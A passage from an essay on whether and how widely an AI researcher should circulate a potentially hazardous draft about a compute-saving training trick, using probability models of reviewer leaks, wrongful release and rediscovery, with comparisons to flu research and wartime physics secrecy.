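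It is harder to say which arrangement is more secure. In a hypothetical example, a field produces 20 hazardous drafts a year, each draft needs three readers, and each reader has a 1 percent chance of having their email stolen that year.

| Arrangement | Readers | Chance of at least one theft | Drafts exposed by each theft | Expected exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New readers for every draft | 60 | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |
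| One standing committee | 3 | 3% | 20 | 0.6 |

The expected number of exposures is the same, but a single breach of the committee would expose every draft at once. A spy would also have a much better reason to target its members. But secure computers and proper training are practical for three people and hardly practical for 60. If these measures reduced each member's risk to 0.2 percent, the committee's expected exposures would fall to 0.12.

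The flu case shows a weakness in permanent review groups that security training would not fix. Such a group can repeat the same mistake, and whoever sets its agenda and chooses its expert witnesses can influence the result. It also cannot know every subject. The NSABB had to consult flu specialists, who had their own reasons to favour publication, and an AI committee would probably have to consult people who work for developers.

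A small permanent group of reviewers, with one specialist added for each draft, would keep most of the advantages. The permanent members should not work for an AI developer, and they should serve limited terms so their knowledge stays current. They might not have much to read. Holtcamp cites a study that screened 3,444 summaries of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health and flagged only 2.9 percent as possibly dual-use. A second study flagged 1.6 percent of 734 laboratory registrations for further review, which found that none of them could readily be used to harm the public. AI researchers have no agreed test for flagging drafts, so the share of AI drafts flagged could be much higher.

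### Where the comparison with AI ideas fails

Someone who learned how to build an atomic bomb in 1940 still needed a large supply of uranium and an industry to process it. A person with a design for a toxin usually has to order DNA, and screening the order provides another chance to stop them. The researcher's trick requires no scarce material, and the companies best able to use it already have the large amount of computing power needed to train large models. Once one of them learns the trick, a supplier or inspector could not easily intervene.

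In AI research, the conclusion is also harder to separate from the dangerous details. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, orders the ways of sharing research from a mere idea, through pseudocode and trained models, to a finished product. Readers normally need more skill to reproduce the work when they get fewer details. Fouchier could announce his result in Malta without giving the mutations, but an AI trick that takes three sentences to describe is nearly complete even when shared only as an idea.

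An embargo on a software flaw can end when engineers have fixed it. No fix would make a cheaper training method harmless, so the researcher can only wait until it becomes obsolete or someone else finds it, which may happen soon. Three teams independently discovered Meltdown, and the Paris and New York physicists detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other. Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret remained useful for years, but mainly because the Germans made a mistake. The flu board made its second recommendation four months after its first. At the rate of progress described earlier, other improvements would save AI developers more than a fifth in that time, exceeding the saving from the researcher's method, though her method could still add to them.

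AI research also lacks the gatekeepers Breit relied on. He could reach most American physicists through a few journal editors, while an AI researcher can post a paper online in minutes. Checking projects before they start, as the flu board recommended, would be difficult too. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest trying this for AI but concede that much of the field develops general abilities with many possible uses. In the researcher's case, checking her original plan would not have revealed her trick.

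The researcher's position is in one respect easier than the virologists'. Health officials in many countries had a good claim to see the flu data, and the plan to restrict it failed largely because nobody could organise their access. Officials don't need to know the best order for training data to protect the public, so if she decides to withhold the rule for ordering it, she can keep it from everyone except the reviewers she has already told.

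## How many readers are worth having

Each additional reviewer makes a wrong decision less likely and a leak more likely. Each one's advice helps less than the last, while the risk of a leak grows by nearly the same amount each time, so at some point the added risk outweighs the value of another opinion. The researcher can use basic probability to find that point if she can roughly estimate how likely each reader is to leak the draft. Nobody has measured how often people leak hazardous AI drafts, so the leak rates in these calculations are illustrative guesses.

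### The chance that at least one reader leaks

Suppose that each of k readers has a probability p of leaking the idea while it is still sensitive, and that one reader's lapse makes another's no more likely. A single reader keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all k of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small, the chance of a leak is close to k times p, so doubling the number of readers nearly doubles it. With four readers, it is 3.9 percent if p is 1 percent, 7.8 percent if p is 2 percent and 18.5 percent if p is 5 percent.

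Conjecture used the same arithmetic to explain why it would not share secrets with its whole staff. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. That figure falls to 21 percent if each person's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent. An author asks far fewer than 30 people about one draft, but even four colleagues who each keep nine secrets out of ten would let the idea out about a third of the time.

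### Readers who leak for the same reason

Readers' chances of leaking are not independent. Two people in one laboratory may have the same lax habits, and a thief who breaks into their university's mail server gets both copies. Suppose that people in nine organisations out of ten each have a 1 percent chance of leaking, and people in the tenth, where security habits are poor, each have a 41 percent chance, so the average is still 5 percent. If all 30 readers belong to one organisation, and nobody knows which kind, the probability that none of them leaks is 67 percent, compared with 21 percent in Conjecture's calculation. For four readers in one organisation, the chance of a leak falls from 18.5 to 12.3 percent.

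So the formula overstates the risk when readers share the same weaknesses. This lower risk is a poor reason to choose four people from one laboratory, because their opinions would add little to one another.

Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. If the idea gets out after only one person has read the draft, everyone knows whom to suspect, but four readers can each expect the blame to fall on someone else. If this raises p from 1 percent for a lone reader to 2 percent for each of four, the chance of a leak among the four doubles from 3.9 to 7.8 percent. An author also tends to ask the people she trusts most first, so each new reader is likely to be riskier than the last. If her four colleagues have leak chances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent and act independently, the total risk is 8.3 percent. Leaving out the last colleague would cut it to 3.5 percent.

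### How the risk grows with time and onward sharing

A reader who has kept a secret for a month can still let it slip in the next one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the arithmetic for a different danger, an AI catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month, meaning the chance that the event happens in that month if it has not happened already, adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. For k readers who each have a monthly hazard h, the chance of a leak within T months is

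1 − e^(−hkT).

If h, each reader's monthly chance of leaking the draft, is 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one of four readers leaks it is 4.7 percent within six months and 17.5 percent within two years. h probably isn't constant. It may be highest in the first weeks, when the idea is fresh and the file is still in the reader's inbox, and rise again when the reader changes jobs.

A leak may also spread beyond the first person who hears it. If everyone who learns the idea tells R others on average, the k readers tell kR people, who tell kR² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected number of people who end up knowing is

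k(1 + R + R² + …) = k/(1 − R).

With four readers, the expected total is 5 people if R is 0.2, 8 if R is 0.5 and 40 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and in practice the idea spreads until no interested people are left to hear it.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally discreet, but someone who hears the idea secondhand hasn't promised to keep it secret. Suppose that each chosen reader tells 0.05 people on average and that everyone further along tells 0.8. The four readers then lead to just one extra person on average. This average is misleading because usually nobody else hears the idea, but each time a reader tells someone, about five people eventually learn it. The author has some influence over whether her readers talk, but very little over the people they tell.

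### Wrong decisions and leaks combined

A harmful idea can get out because the author wrongly releases it or because a reader leaks it after she has rightly decided to withhold it. If q_k is the chance of a wrongful release with k reviewers, the total chance that the idea gets out is

P_k = q_k + (1 − q_k)(1 − (1 − p)^k).

When the judges' errors correlate at 0.5, the averaging model described earlier gives a q_k of 15.9 percent with no reviewer, 12.4 percent with one, 11.0 with two, 10.3 with three and 9.8 with four. The table combines these values with four possible leak rates.

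| Outside readers | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 15.6% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 13.4% | 16.8% | 26.6% |

At a leak rate of 5 percent, the researcher should ask nobody to read the draft. At 2 percent she should ask one colleague, and at 1 percent two. At 0.5 percent she should ask all four, though the fourth makes almost no difference.

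The same model yields a rule for adding one more reader. Going from k readers to k + 1 reduces the total risk if

p < (q_k − q_(k+1))/(1 − q_(k+1)).

The first reader is worth having if their chance of leaking the idea is below 3.9 percent, or about one in 25. The limit is 1.5 percent for the second reader, 0.8 percent for the third and 0.5 percent for the fourth. An author who can't estimate that chance precisely can still ask whether it is above or below one in 25 for a particular colleague.

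### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The basic model assumes that the draft is harmful and that any leak does as much harm as publication. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the highest leak risk at which the first reader would still be worth consulting.

| Situation | Highest acceptable leak chance for the first reader |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.9% |
| Reader's errors closely match the author's (ρ = 0.8) | 1.5% |
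| Reader's errors are unrelated to the author's (ρ = 0) | 8.7% |
| Author overrates release by 0.5 and the reader doesn't | 14.3% |
| Both overrate release by 0.5 | 3.7% |
| A leak does a fifth of the harm of publication | 19.7% |
| Draft is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial | 7.9% |
| Author releases only if the estimated value exceeds +1 | 1.2% |

A like-minded friend must be more than five times as discreet as a reader whose errors are unrelated to the author's to be equally worth asking. An author who tends to overrate the value of release gains most from an unbiased outsider. At a leak rate of 5 percent, consulting one cuts her total risk from 30.9 to 23.4 percent, but consulting a second would raise it slightly.

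A leak to one person usually does less harm than a public post. If it does only a fifth as much, a 5 percent leak rate has about the same effect as a 1 percent rate in the basic model, and two readers are best. But the researcher cannot assume this for every reader. The harm is close to zero if her university colleague tells a historian, but it may be a large part of the harm from publication if the colleague at the AI company tells his manager.

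If the draft is beneficial, a leak does no harm. The main error is then withholding it, and every extra reader makes that less likely. If the researcher thinks harm and benefit are equally likely, a leak counts half as much in her decision as it would if she knew the draft was harmful, so she can accept about twice the leak risk.

An idea's shelf life, the time until it is worth nothing, matters because a leak tends to come later than publication would. If the idea loses value steadily over that time and each reader has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking it in any month, a leak does on average about half the harm of immediate release. Three readers are then best for a shelf life of six months, and one is best for two years. For five years it is best to ask nobody, because each reader would have to stay silent for so long.

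The model does not count the improvements reviewers make to the work. At a leak rate of 5 percent, the first reader adds 0.9 percentage points to the total risk, so his corrections justify that risk if their value exceeds about a hundredth of the harm a wrongful release would do. The researcher hopes to publish the part of her draft about AI models' inner workings, and corrections to that part may well be worth that much. Corrections to the ordering rule alone would improve a harmful idea, which is no benefit if she ends up withholding it.

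All of this depends on reviewers being able to foresee the effects of releasing a draft. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared reviewers' scores for submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025 with a citation-based measure of how far each paper later redirected research. The two were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.005 in either direction. The reviewers were judging quality, so the result does not show how well they would have predicted influence. Noisier judgement alone would have little effect on the acceptable leak risk. Doubling everyone's errors would lower the limit for the first reader from 3.9 to 3.7 percent, because the author would need more help but the reader's help would be worse. But if a reader's opinion contained no information about the effects of release, even a tiny leak risk would be too much.

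### Asking one reader at a time

Sending a draft to several people at once can expose it to readers whose answers won't affect the decision. Suppose the researcher and two colleagues each vote yes or no on release, and the majority decides. If the first colleague agrees with her, the second cannot change the result. In the model, with a harmful draft and a correlation of 0.5, she and the first colleague agree 81 percent of the time. If she sends the draft to the second only after a disagreement, she needs 1.2 readers on average instead of 2. At a leak rate of 5 percent per reader, this lowers the chance of a leak from 9.8 to 5.9 percent without changing any decision.

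The saving can be larger when she is looking for a single fact. Suppose her trick is harmful because it saves more computing power in large models than in small ones, and each of her four colleagues has a 30 percent chance of knowing something that shows this. Whether she asks them together or in turn, she has a 76 percent chance of finding out. If she asks in turn and stops at the first convincing answer, she needs 2.5 readers on average. If each reader has a 2 percent chance of leaking the draft, asking in turn cuts the total chance of a leak from 7.8 to 5.0 percent.

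She could also consult someone only when her own estimate favours release, and then release the draft only if the average of the two estimates is positive. If the draft is harmful, she asks for advice 15.9 percent of the time and wrongly releases it 9.3 percent of the time. Even with a leak rate of 5 percent, the total risk is 9.7 percent, well below the 15.9 percent she faces if she decides alone. But nobody corrects her when she is too cautious, so her chance of wrongly withholding a beneficial draft rises from 15.9 to 18.9 percent. If the two kinds of draft are equally common, her average error is 14.3 percent, compared with 14.6 percent if she always consults one reader. The rule therefore suits an author who fears a wrongful release more than a lost benefit.

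An author should stop consulting readers when no answer the next one could plausibly give would change her decision, or when that reader's leak risk exceeds the limit for his place in the sequence. She should start with the person who offers the most information for the least risk, who may not be the greatest expert. She should also fix the stopping rule before the first reply arrives. If she instead keeps asking until someone approves, any one reader's approval will release the draft, and no reader's objection can prevent it.

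Asking in turn causes the same delays as staged disclosure, so it suits ideas with a long shelf life best.

### If the leak rate is unknown

A critic could object that the calculation is useless because nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. The surveys of journal reviewers are compatible with per-manuscript rates from about 0.2 to 11 percent, and even across a narrower range the table's recommendation varies from four readers to none. An author could pick a value of p that justifies what she already wanted to do.

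The table can't give her an exact number of readers, as the objection says, but it can show which mistakes would add the most risk. If she knows only that p is between 0.5 and 5 percent, asking one reader is the safest choice, because her total risk is then never more than 1.2 percentage points above that of the best possible choice. Asking nobody would put her 4.2 points above it if p turned out to be 0.5 percent, and asking all four would put her 10.7 points above it if p turned out to be 5 percent.

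If she is unsure of the leak rate, she should use the average of the possible rates rather than a middle value, because the total risk from a single reader depends on that average. The highest rates contribute most to it. If 0.5, 1.6 and 5 percent seem equally likely, the average is about 2.4 percent, and at that rate it is still worth asking one person but not two.

There is more recent evidence about what follows a leak than about how often leaks occur. *Agora* (2026) describes a collective project in which contributors' AI research agents built on one another's results through a shared record. Other accounts began follow-on work within six hours on 194 of the 232 results that set a new best score. Among those results, the median attracted three other accounts. These contributors were looking for such improvements and could see each one immediately, so the figures are close to the fastest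 spread one could expect. They suggest that R can exceed 1 when an idea reaches people who are already working on the problem and can test it with few resources. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that algorithmic secrets are poorly protected and can readily cross national borders. Their remark is about AI developers and they give no measurements, but it is a reason not to assume the lowest leak rates for a reader who works at one.

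An author who shares these doubts should assume p is at the higher end of the range and treat a leak to anyone working in her area as nearly equivalent to publication.

### If the worst outcomes matter most

Another objection is that averages obscure the worst outcomes. If a draft might help someone cause mass deaths, even a 1 percent chance of a leak could be intolerable, so the difference between 14.2 and 14.6 percent seems irrelevant.

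Making the harm larger does not by itself change the best number of readers. If the harm were a thousand times greater, a wrongful release and a leak would both be a thousand times worse, so the comparison between them would stay the same. An author who refuses all advice because a leak would be catastrophic still has a 15.9 percent chance of causing the catastrophe herself through a wrongful release.

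The best number of readers does change if she responds to the danger by demanding stronger evidence before release. If she releases the draft only when its estimated value is above +1, instead of above zero, her chance of wrongly releasing it is 2.3 percent if she decides alone and 1.0 percent with one reviewer. The reviewer has less error to correct than he would at the lower threshold, so showing him the draft is worthwhile only if his leak risk is below 1.2 percent. If her standard is so high that she would withhold the draft whatever anyone said, a reviewer would add risk without improving the decision, so she should show it to nobody.

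The severity of the worst outcome depends on the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows roughly fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain. At that combined fifteenfold pace, the researcher's saving of a fifth equals about one month of progress at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to the amount of computing power behind them. One modest efficiency trick is therefore unlikely to decide who builds the most capable system.

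The same study gives more reason for concern about abilities that don't require the largest models. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50 over the period. An idea that greatly reduces the computing power needed for a dangerous ability could quickly reach many people. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page puts the lag for cyber abilities at six to seven months. The four-month average may be too low, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. These figures describe whole models, not single ideas, but they suggest that an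 ability a company gained from a leaked draft could be available to everyone within about a year. An author whose draft could spread a dangerous ability in this way has good reason to use the stricter limit of 1.2 percent, while the researcher with the training trick can reasonably use the ordinary one.

### If others will soon find the idea anyway

A leak matters less if the idea is about to appear elsewhere, and AI advances have sometimes been reproduced within months. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024 without fully explaining how it worked. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated it with its R1 model within a few months, and concludes that information about improvements seems to leak out quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that several other companies followed, sometimes with several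 times less computing power. It also notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

In both cases, however, the rivals had seen that the method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories work hard on a result once they know it is possible. Rivals get no such signal from a shelved draft. The o1 example therefore shows how fast an idea can spread after a visible success, which is a reason to take hints and leaks seriously, but it is weak evidence of how soon someone would find an idea that nobody has heard of.

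*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) reports a more direct test. ShadowMiner is a program that reads AI papers and proposes research hypotheses. Choi gave it only literature from before January 2026, then checked whether its 103 hypotheses appeared in papers published over roughly the next nine months. A language model judged that 40 did, or 27 counting only papers whose first release date was certain. The same model found just one match when it compared the hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics, so it was not approving everything. But a second model rejected 22 of the 40 matches, leaving 18 that both accepted, and no person has checked them.

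If such ideas appear at a steady rate, half would be in print after about 13 months using the count of 40, or after about 32 months using the count of 18. Between 72 and 88 percent would still be unpublished after six months. The researcher's trick might take longer to appear, because ShadowMiner looks for visible gaps in the published literature, whereas she found her ordering rule by accident. On the other hand, the test could not detect discoveries that companies kept secret.

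Evidence from finished models also suggests that good techniques do not always spread fast. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers consistently got more performance than others from the same computing power. Among smaller models, the most efficient developer needed up to 61 times less computing power than the least efficient to reach the same performance. Such large differences would be hard to explain if every useful method became common knowledge within a few months. However, better data, skilled engineers and training on other models' answers could account for part of the gap, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. The study therefore cannot show how long any particular secret lasted.

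Rediscovery would also make a wrongful release less harmful, so it does not favour more readers as strongly as the objection implies. It affects the best number of readers mainly through timing, because a leak does no damage once someone else has published. Choi's test implies waits of one to three years, which are closest to the two-year shelf life considered above, for which one reader was best. If another group publishes the ordering rule in the meantime, the researcher can send her draft to as many people as she likes.
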